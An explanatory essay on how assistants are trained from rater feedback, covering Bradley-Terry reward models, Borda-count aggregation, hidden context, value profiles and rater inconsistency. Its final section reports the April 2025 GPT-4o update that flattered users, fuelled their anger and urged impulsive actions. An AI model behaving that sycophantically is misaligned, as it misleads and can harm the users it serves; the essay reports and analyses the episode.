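# Eliciting individual users' values in assistants trained on rater feedback

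## How is an assistant trained on rater feedback, and what are a user's values?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text. Given a letter to an advice column, a model at that stage might continue the letter instead of answering it. Its developer therefore trains it further, and much of that training uses the judgements of raters. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who judges the assistant's answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce answers that the developer estimates raters will prefer. A user is a person the assistant serves, who usually has not rated any of the answers used in training.

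Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have been offered a better-paid job in another city, that their partner wants to stay where they are, and that they do not know what to do. The assistant's reply will depend a good deal on how raters who do not know the user chose between answers to other people's questions.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model that is now long out of date. The team started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four answers yield six comparisons and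 nine yield 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

In the last step, the assistant answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater read the answers at this stage. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the assistant drifted far from the model trained to imitate the contractors, because optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates.

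To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. Developers take it from a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If u(a) and u(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses a over b is:

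P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Suppose answer a to the job question proposes taking the job for a trial year and travelling home at weekends, while answer b proposes staying and using the offer to negotiate a rise. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the probability of choosing a is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%.

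Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b, so a less probable choice changes the scores more. The formula doesn't include who made the choice, which matters once one model is fitted to many raters' choices.

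Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the separate reward model. When RLHF includes the penalty for drifting, the best model it could reach takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer's score therefore equals a constant times the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the shared term cancels, leaving only the two models' probabilities. The developer can then train the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs need not come from raters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with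 Human Value Profiles*, applied DPO to pairs in which one answer strongly expressed a particular value and the other did not.

RLHF clearly achieves its aim. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But these raters were also contractors. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their labellers "are not the users who generated the prompts", and that what a user intended could differ from what a labeller took the prompt to mean.

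### Who the raters are, and what they follow

In 2022 OpenAI hired a small pool of about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a screening test. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (The worked example uses the same figure by coincidence.) To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons.

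These contractors followed written instructions rather than only their own preferences. They asked the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room and tried to infer what the person who wrote each prompt had wanted. InstructGPT tended to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer, and the researchers suspected that this was partly because they had asked labellers to reward epistemic humility. The researchers also changed the instructions to suit the purpose, asking labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

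By 2026 the workforce was far larger. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors on the project rate and criticise replies, checking, among other things, that the replies do not flatter the user too much. According to an internal document Cox obtained, over ten thousand contractors work across such projects. Some of them work for Mercor, a company that says it hires experts for their judgement. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the project's reviewers sometimes see a whole conversation rather than a single prompt, but do not see the user's name.

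Work on Google's models seems to be similar. In a Guardian report that Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a worker who had rated answers for Gemini described receiving a prompt and two responses and choosing the one that best fitted the guidelines. That response may differ from the one the rater would want, and both may differ from the one that would help the person who asked. Laboratories and their suppliers normally keep the guidelines private. OpenAI released its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

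### How far models and written specifications have taken over

A developer can also use a model as the rater. In this method, called AI feedback, the model judges an answer, or a pair of answers, against written rules. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early case in which OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 to detect whether GPT-4's own answers broke a set of human-written rules. Some requirements can be checked without a model. If a prompt asks for an answer in lower case, a few lines of code can check which of two answers meets that requirement.

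Besides collecting ratings, developers now write long public documents that set out how an assistant should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its own a constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists the Model Spec's topics, which include conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty, personality and style. Such a document states an aim, but the developer still needs some training signal to move the model towards it. OpenAI said in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it trains its models to align with the document and that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

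Human ratings are therefore still used in training, but they are no longer the only source of feedback. In May 2025, OpenAI described training ChatGPT on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" and then on reward signals "from a variety of sources" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training aimed at the values in the constitution. It also describes crowd workers helping to improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It is hard for outsiders to establish how the work is divided between people and machines, because commercial RLHF is closed. Lambert points out that no independent party can check whether a finished model reflects the specification its raters received.

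Some of the judgements recorded as human evidently come from a model. OpenAI's rules forbid reviewers to use AI, even for grammar or translation, but suppliers have dismissed several contractors for using it anyway, and one contractor told Cox that this happens "all the time".

### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

Whoever does the rating, developers must still decide what the assistant should be faithful to. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Ouyang and colleagues listed several candidates, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and said they chose the user's inferred intention "for simplicity". In the job offer example, these candidates call for different responses.

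An instruction is what the user tells the assistant to do, such as "list the pros and cons of moving". OpenAI gives instructions a formal standing in *our approach to the model spec*, where it asks for models that follow a chain of command made up of the specification and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An intention is what the user hopes to achieve by giving the instruction. The user who asks for pros and cons may want help raising the subject at home.

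A preference is a ranking of one option above another in a particular situation. For example, this user would rather take the job than decline it, or read a short answer than a long one. An interest is what would be good for the user, whether or not they want it. If rent in the new city would use up the whole pay rise, moving for the money is against their interest, however strongly they prefer it.

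A value is something a person holds important across situations, such as security, independence, loyalty or wealth. It need not be a moral principle. In reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward, and Lambert warns in *The Nature of Preferences* that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two senses.

Preferences and values can vary independently. Two people may both prefer to decline a job in another city, one out of loyalty to a partner and the other from dread of an unfamiliar place. If the company then offered to let them work from home, an assistant that had recorded only their shared preference would have little basis for advising either of them. A person may also reverse their preference after learning what the rent is, even though their values have not changed. People also hold values that conflict, and advice most often depends on their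 value priorities, meaning the relative weight they give those values.

### Schwartz's map of values

Researchers need a common list of values to compare people's priorities. Much of the work on assistants uses one from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory distinguishes 19 values in four larger groups. The theory describes what people care about without ranking the values, and each person ranks them for themselves.

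| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation; hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power through wealth; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation (keeping things as they are) | Personal security; security of society; tradition; conformity to rules; conformity with other people (not upsetting them); humility |
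| Self-transcendence | Being dependable to those close to one; caring for those close to one; concern for people in general; care for nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so the last row of the table borders on the first. Neighbouring values share a motive and tend to be compatible, while opposite values tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism, face and humility sit near the borders between groups. The arrangement implies that no answer can serve all 19 values at once, because a reply that favours achievement will usually give less weight to caring.

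Researchers usually measure a person's priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Its full version has 57 items, three for each value. Each item describes a person to whom something is important, and the respondent rates from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave the questionnaire to 959 people from a nationally representative American sample. They followed the standard scoring method, which averages the ratings for each value and then subtracts the respondent's average across all the values.

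Subtracting each person's average corrects for people who mark everything high. Someone who gives achievement a 5.0 but averages 5.2 overall ends up at −0.2, while someone who gives it a 4.0 but averages 3.4 ends up at +0.6. Achievement ranks higher among the second person's priorities, although the first person gave it the higher mark. The resulting 19 numbers form a value profile, which shows how much each value matters to a person relative to their other values, but not whether they care about achievement more than someone else does in absolute terms.

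Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice. By that count, an assistant can answer most requests for advice without a value profile, and requests for code or recipes need one even less often.

### What would change the advice about the job

The job offer belongs to the 25%. It appears to set achievement and wealth against caring and dependability. Suppose two users are in identical circumstances, but one has a profile that peaks at achievement and self-direction in action, and the other's peaks at dependability and personal security. Good advice to the first user might treat the move as a serious possibility and focus on making it bearable for the partner through a trial period, a date for reviewing the decision, and money set aside for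 travel. The second user might be better served by advice on how to use the offer to win a rise from their present employer, and how to turn down a good job without later resenting the partner for it.

The tension may also be a less obvious one. Poole and Jahanbakhsh concede that the same situation may raise different values for different people. A third user may care little about the salary but a great deal about tradition, because taking the job would mean leaving the town where their family has always lived.

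A value profile leaves out the user's circumstances, which can reverse the advice even when the values stay the same. Valuing personal security favors moving if the couple are in debt, but staying if the new employer looks shaky. The advice also depends on whether the partner could find work in the other city, whether there are children at school, and whether the couple have lived apart before and how that went. The partner has value priorities too, which the assistant learns about only from the user. The right reply also depends on whether the user wants one clear recommendation or help thinking aloud.

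A rater who reads only the request knows none of this. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, but the task in the job question is clear. So a rater would choose between the trial year and the negotiated rise, guessing the missing facts or taking them from their own life.

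## Why can an assistant that pleases most raters serve a particular user badly?

Two raters who fill in the missing facts differently may choose different answers to the job question, and each may be right about the user they have in mind. The reward model receives both choices without the assumptions behind them and must give each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, because developers usually combine ratings anonymously. The rater's standard is too, if the developer told some raters to reward helpfulness and others harmlessness.

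Facts about the user matter too. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that doctors may need different answers to medical questions than other people do, and that good advice on etiquette can vary with where someone lives. They note that raters often agree on only about 65% of choices between two answers, and they attribute this partly to missing context of this kind. A reward model can take such facts into account once the user includes them in the prompt, as when a student reveals something about their income by mentioning that they can't pay the fees.

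### How pooled training settles disagreements

Pooled training fits one model to many people's ratings without recording whose they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when it uses Bradley and Terry's formula, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the candidates:

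BC(a) = [P(a over b₁) + P(a over b₂) + … + P(a over bₙ)] / n

The sum runs over all n candidates, including a itself, and the comparison of a with itself counts as one half.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until no small change reduces the penalty. Raising one answer's score slightly changes the penalty in proportion to the answer's predicted win rate minus its actual win rate, both averaged over the candidates. At the best fit this difference must be zero, so each answer's predicted average equals its actual average, which is its Borda count. Because all the answers are compared with the same candidates, the predicted average rises with the score along the same curve for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

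The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer, but a real reward model has neither. Its scores all depend on the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a result in which a simple model of this kind scores one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. So the theorem describes the scores the method is meant to produce, which a trained model may not learn. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, however, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

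### The college-admissions example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which content they find more helpful. Most come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The original example gives no utilities (numbers for how much each group values each kind of content), so the ones below are illustrative.

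| Content | Worth to high-income users (80%) | Worth to low-income users (20%) | Borda count | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Campus visits | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Grant information | 0.8 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.64 |

If raters come from the two groups in the same proportions and always choose the option worth more to them, all of them choose essay tips over campus visits, and 80% choose essay tips over grant information. Essay tips therefore get a Borda count of (0.5 + 1 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.77. Campus visits always lose to essay tips but beat grant information 80% of the time, for a count of (0 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.43. Grant information is chosen only by the low-income raters and finishes last with (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.30. Yet its expected utility, the average worth over all users, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.64, by far the highest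 of the three.

Fitting Bradley and Terry's formula to these choices gives scores of about 2.60 for essay tips, 0.70 for campus visits and 0 for grant information. From these scores, the formula predicts that essay tips will beat grant information 93% of the time and will beat campus visits 87% of the time. The true figures are 80% and 100%. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to 180%, as the true figures do, and the proof relies on the two totals being equal.

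The figure of 10 doesn't affect the ranking. If grant information had been worth only 1.01 to low-income users, they would have made the same choices, and the reward model would have learned the same scores. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general point with two imaginary populations choosing between answers a and b, where a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Raters split evenly in both populations, even though b is better on average in the first and a is better in the second.

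Real raters are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency carries some information, since people presumably waver more between answers they value about equally. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this information helps. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how strongly differences in utility affect raters' choices. At β = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. If each rater supplies one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best achievable average utility is at least (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) times what the method delivers, or about 2.5 times at β = 5. For RLHF, the gap can be even larger. These results describe worst cases and don't show how close ordinary rating data come to them.

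Ignoring intensity can be defended. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that an assistant that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Calculating the expected utility of 2.64 also requires assuming that a unit of worth to one student equals a unit of worth to another, which no rating can establish. Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the Borda count and expected utility then put the answers in the same order. In the college example, the ranking is distorted because a difference between the groups affects one answer far more than the others.

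Maximizing expected utility instead would not serve everyone either. It would give grant information to all users, including the 80% for whom it is the least useful of the three answers. Essay tips suit those users best but would leave each low-income student 9 units worse off than grant information would. No single answer is best for both groups, so asking even one question about income could improve on the best single answer.

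### Why compromise answers do well

The Borda count can disagree with majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which most raters always choose the answer with the higher expected utility, and pooled training still puts the wrong answer first. Their numbers fit the job offer reasonably well. Suppose 60% of people value a reply proposing the trial year at 10, and the rest value it at 0. A reply that lists considerations on both sides is worth 3 to nine in ten people and 1 to the others, and everyone values a suggestion to see a careers adviser at 2. The trial year has the highest expected utility, at 6 against 2.8 and 2, and 60% of raters choose it over either alternative. But its Borda count is 0.57, while the list of considerations scores 0.60 because 90% of raters prefer it to the careers adviser suggestion.

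Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. The result also depends on which candidates are included. Without the careers adviser, the trial year would come first. Adding several paraphrases of one candidate can also change the other candidates' scores, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A language model usually writes the candidates and tends to repeat the same few answers in slightly different words, so the ranking can depend on the model's habits as well as the raters' opinions.

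### Keeping track of who chose what

A developer can detect some hidden context without knowing who the raters are. Distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, assigns each answer a range of scores instead of one number, and a wide range suggests disagreement. They tried it on data in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they combined the halves, the figure fell to 53%. Because the prompts in the original data made it clear which standard applied, they first had to relabel half of the data with GPT-3.5 to keep the standard hidden.

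A developer can learn from a wide range that people disagree about an answer, but not which side a particular user is on. That requires data linking each choice to the person who made it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains such ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community.

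Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see, and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. A pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the participant's survey, so a researcher can study one person's ratings together or compare people who asked about the same thing. For instance, seven religious participants and seven non-religious ones wrote near-identical prompts asking whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people who had raised the same subject. PRISM-X, a later experiment, builds on this work.

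Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others picked at random. Luck alone would give 25%, but most of the time participants still preferred another model. When 100 white participants chose the model instead of a representative 100, average satisfaction across the whole sample was higher, but non-white participants were worse off. The participants were all English speakers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so PRISM probably understates how much people differ.

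### When all the candidates are alike

Recording who chose an answer helps only if the candidate answers differed in ways that matter to that person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, a religious rater will choose by length or tone, and the data will show no disagreement about religion.

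To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared three answers to each, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Most prompts concerned one of two contrasts that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first sets tradition and religion against secular reasoning, and the second sets economic and physical security against self-expression. Each participant saw 20 prompts in their own language and chose among the three prepared answers and an ordinary one from the model Llama 3.3. The researchers scored each choice of a prepared answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores on each contrast.

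In every country the averages clustered around the balanced position, with substantial numbers of people in all four corners. Some of that spread must be noise, because each participant saw only about 14 prompts across the two contrasts, and someone choosing at random would also end up near the middle, with some scatter. But noise cannot explain the models' positions. The researchers had 21 models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to judge the values in the answers. In English, almost every result fell in the corner for secular reasoning and self-expression, which held only 41% of the human scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security. Newer models may behave differently.

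Developers usually have a model write candidate answers independently. When a model wrote four this way, on average only 15% of sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one stressing security. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write all four answers together so that they "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional answer and 53% contained one stressing security.

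The change also improved the results of training. The researchers used PRISM's prompts to try to train Llama models towards each of the four values in turn, with GPT-4o choosing the candidate answer that best expressed the target value. With independently written candidates, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, the experiment tests whether the candidates made the values learnable and does not show that any real user was happier.

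Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree over the same candidates. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which gives methods that learn individual preferences more data per person.

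### Should assistants learn individual preferences?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop training for an average user, who may not exist. Any way of combining conflicting preferences favours some people over others. She cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once, but only as motivation, and she concedes that it does not apply directly to reward models.

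Gârbacea argues that mismatches accumulate across preferences. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on their pooled feedback will favour directness, and a user who prefers caveats may also be in the minority on formality and detail. If three such preferences were independent and each split 60 to 40, an assistant that always followed the majority would suit only 22% of users on all three. Gârbacea adds that personalisation would respect people's right to define their own values and help users with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off.

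That last claim holds only if the assistant learns each person's preferences accurately and efficiently. As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but that benchmark tests personalised language tasks, which are quite different from advising people whose values conflict. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed that the field had no standard way to assess personalised preference learning.

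Many tasks have answers that almost everyone would call good. A user who wants a bug fixed needs the program to run, whatever their values. Pooling ratings helps in these cases because everyone's ratings teach the model the same thing. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared pooled models with models trained on one person's judgements in two studies. In the first, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple-picker was behaving respectfully, and they agreed only modestly. The individual models predicted each person's later judgements with 59% accuracy, while a pooled model reached 48%, no better than guessing, despite having 21 times as much data. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and they agreed somewhat more. The pooled model came within two percentage points of the individual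 models when both used a list of each dilemma's features, and beat them by 77% to 67% when both learned from images. The studies had only 30 participants, all recruited at one university, so they are weak evidence, but the results fit the expectation that pooling works better when people agree more.

Gârbacea discusses a version of this objection, that today's assistants are good enough for most people. She replies that satisfied users have never tried a personalised assistant, and that average satisfaction can be high even when a minority is badly served. Kirk and colleagues' results support the second part of her reply, but the first would apply to any product that nobody has built yet.

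Others object that shared standards protect users. If an assistant behaves differently with everyone, auditors cannot easily check it, and users cannot know whether they are getting the same quality of help as other people. Gârbacea accepts this and proposes what she calls bounded personalisation. An assistant would adapt its tone, length and level of expertise freely, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone. On value-laden subjects, she would allow personalisation only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. The job offer is one of these subjects, so her scheme permits an assistant to take the user's values into account but leaves open how far it should go.

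In the college example, telling every student about grants can work better than guessing each student's income and giving those who seem high-income essay tips instead. Each high-income student gains 0.2 from a correct guess, and each low-income student mistaken for a high-income one loses 9. There are four high-income students for every low-income one, so even if the assistant never mistakes a high-income student for a low-income one, guessing does worse on average once it misjudges more than about 9% of the low-income students.

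## Do ratings show what people value, even when users give them?

Pooled training fails some users because people disagree. Recording who gave each rating helps only if a person's ratings reflect something stable about that person. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that the same person can give inconsistent answers.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

The political scientist Philip Converse studied surveys that asked people the same political questions on separate occasions. On several issues, people's earlier and later answers correlated so weakly that many seemed to be answering almost at random. In 1964 Converse concluded that they had no attitude on those issues for a survey to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when "I don't know" is an option.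 A rater who has to pick one of two answers is in a similar position to someone taking a survey without that option.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms at the moment of being asked, so it depends on how the question is put. In a classic experiment from 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles. One gamble had a good chance of a modest prize, and the other had a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but, when asked to put a price on each, named a higher price for the riskier one. They can't have been reading both answers off a single ranking in their heads. Ratings come in both forms, as rankings in InstructGPT's training and as scores in PRISM. The same person might therefore choose one reply to the job question and give the other a higher score. (Whether asking can also change people's deeper values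 is a separate question.)

Raters may also hold firm views but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. Given the job question, the first might choose a list of considerations, the second a reply that acknowledges how hard the decision is, and the third the trial year. Each would make the same choice next week, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should clarify the question in such cases, and personalise only when people's values really differ. But differences in interpretation are hard to separate from differences in values, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive may well want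 emotional support when they ask for help.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They first found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

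The PRISM figure overstates the problem. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the answers were different, so the person may have liked one answer better. In another 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all the same, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

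Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, relying largely on their own judgement of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content. All 44 cases were contradictory ratings, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, so a greeting may get a lower score when it appears next to a warmer one.

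Wording also affected ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To see whether inconsistency affects the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme:

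inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of their ratings were picked at random

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across all prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out people with high ratios moved mean ratings by 13.2 points and, for 18.6% of prompts, changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

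Both figures look too high for what they describe. The 13.2 points is the difference in mean harm rating between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher ratings, and the less consistent half. The halves are about equal in size, so removing one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To find the majority's verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Even 11% would matter to a developer using the verdicts as safety labels, although some borderline verdicts would probably also change if half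 the raters were removed at random.

### What inconsistency can mean

A careful rater can also have a high ratio. Two PluriHarms prompts, for example, concern pupils' records at a school. One asks how the school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps. On average, people rated the second 23 points more harmful. Someone who judges each prompt on its details will give widely varying ratings within a theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything about children's data will look very consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, since treating a whole theme as harmful is one way to get a low ratio.

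Inconsistency can also reflect ambivalence. A user who cares about both their career and their partner may prefer the trial year on Monday and the negotiated rise on Tuesday, depending on what is on their mind. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of political opinions, in which people hold many considerations and answer from whichever are salient at the time. Such a person does have values, but wavers because two of them carry similar weight.

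Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this. They write that someone who chooses a over b in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Bradley and Terry's formula would represent this preference as a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical ratings. But the two call for different treatment, because a developer can learn nothing about someone's values from a non-attitude, while a user who is torn may want help with the conflict. Removing inconsistent raters would also remove those who are torn.

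Repeating some questions is a cheap way to check how stable a person's ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Averaging many ratings tends to remove random wavering, but not the effects of wording that every rater sees. Lambert notes that people's preferences can also shift as they work through a long series of examples. Developers can't easily avoid inconsistency by choosing different raters, since age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were. It is also not known whether filtering or reweighting raters by their consistency would produce a better reward model.

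### When ChatGPT's users supplied the ratings

Users seem better placed than raters to judge an answer, because they know facts that a rater has to guess and they experience the consequences. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' judgements more influence over ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting model within days.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, on 24 and 25 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

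The effect of an extra signal depends on its weight relative to the others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank reply to the job question scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs have 20%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.66. If each has 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65.

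OpenAI believes that something like this happened. It wrote that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. It added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment and gave no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

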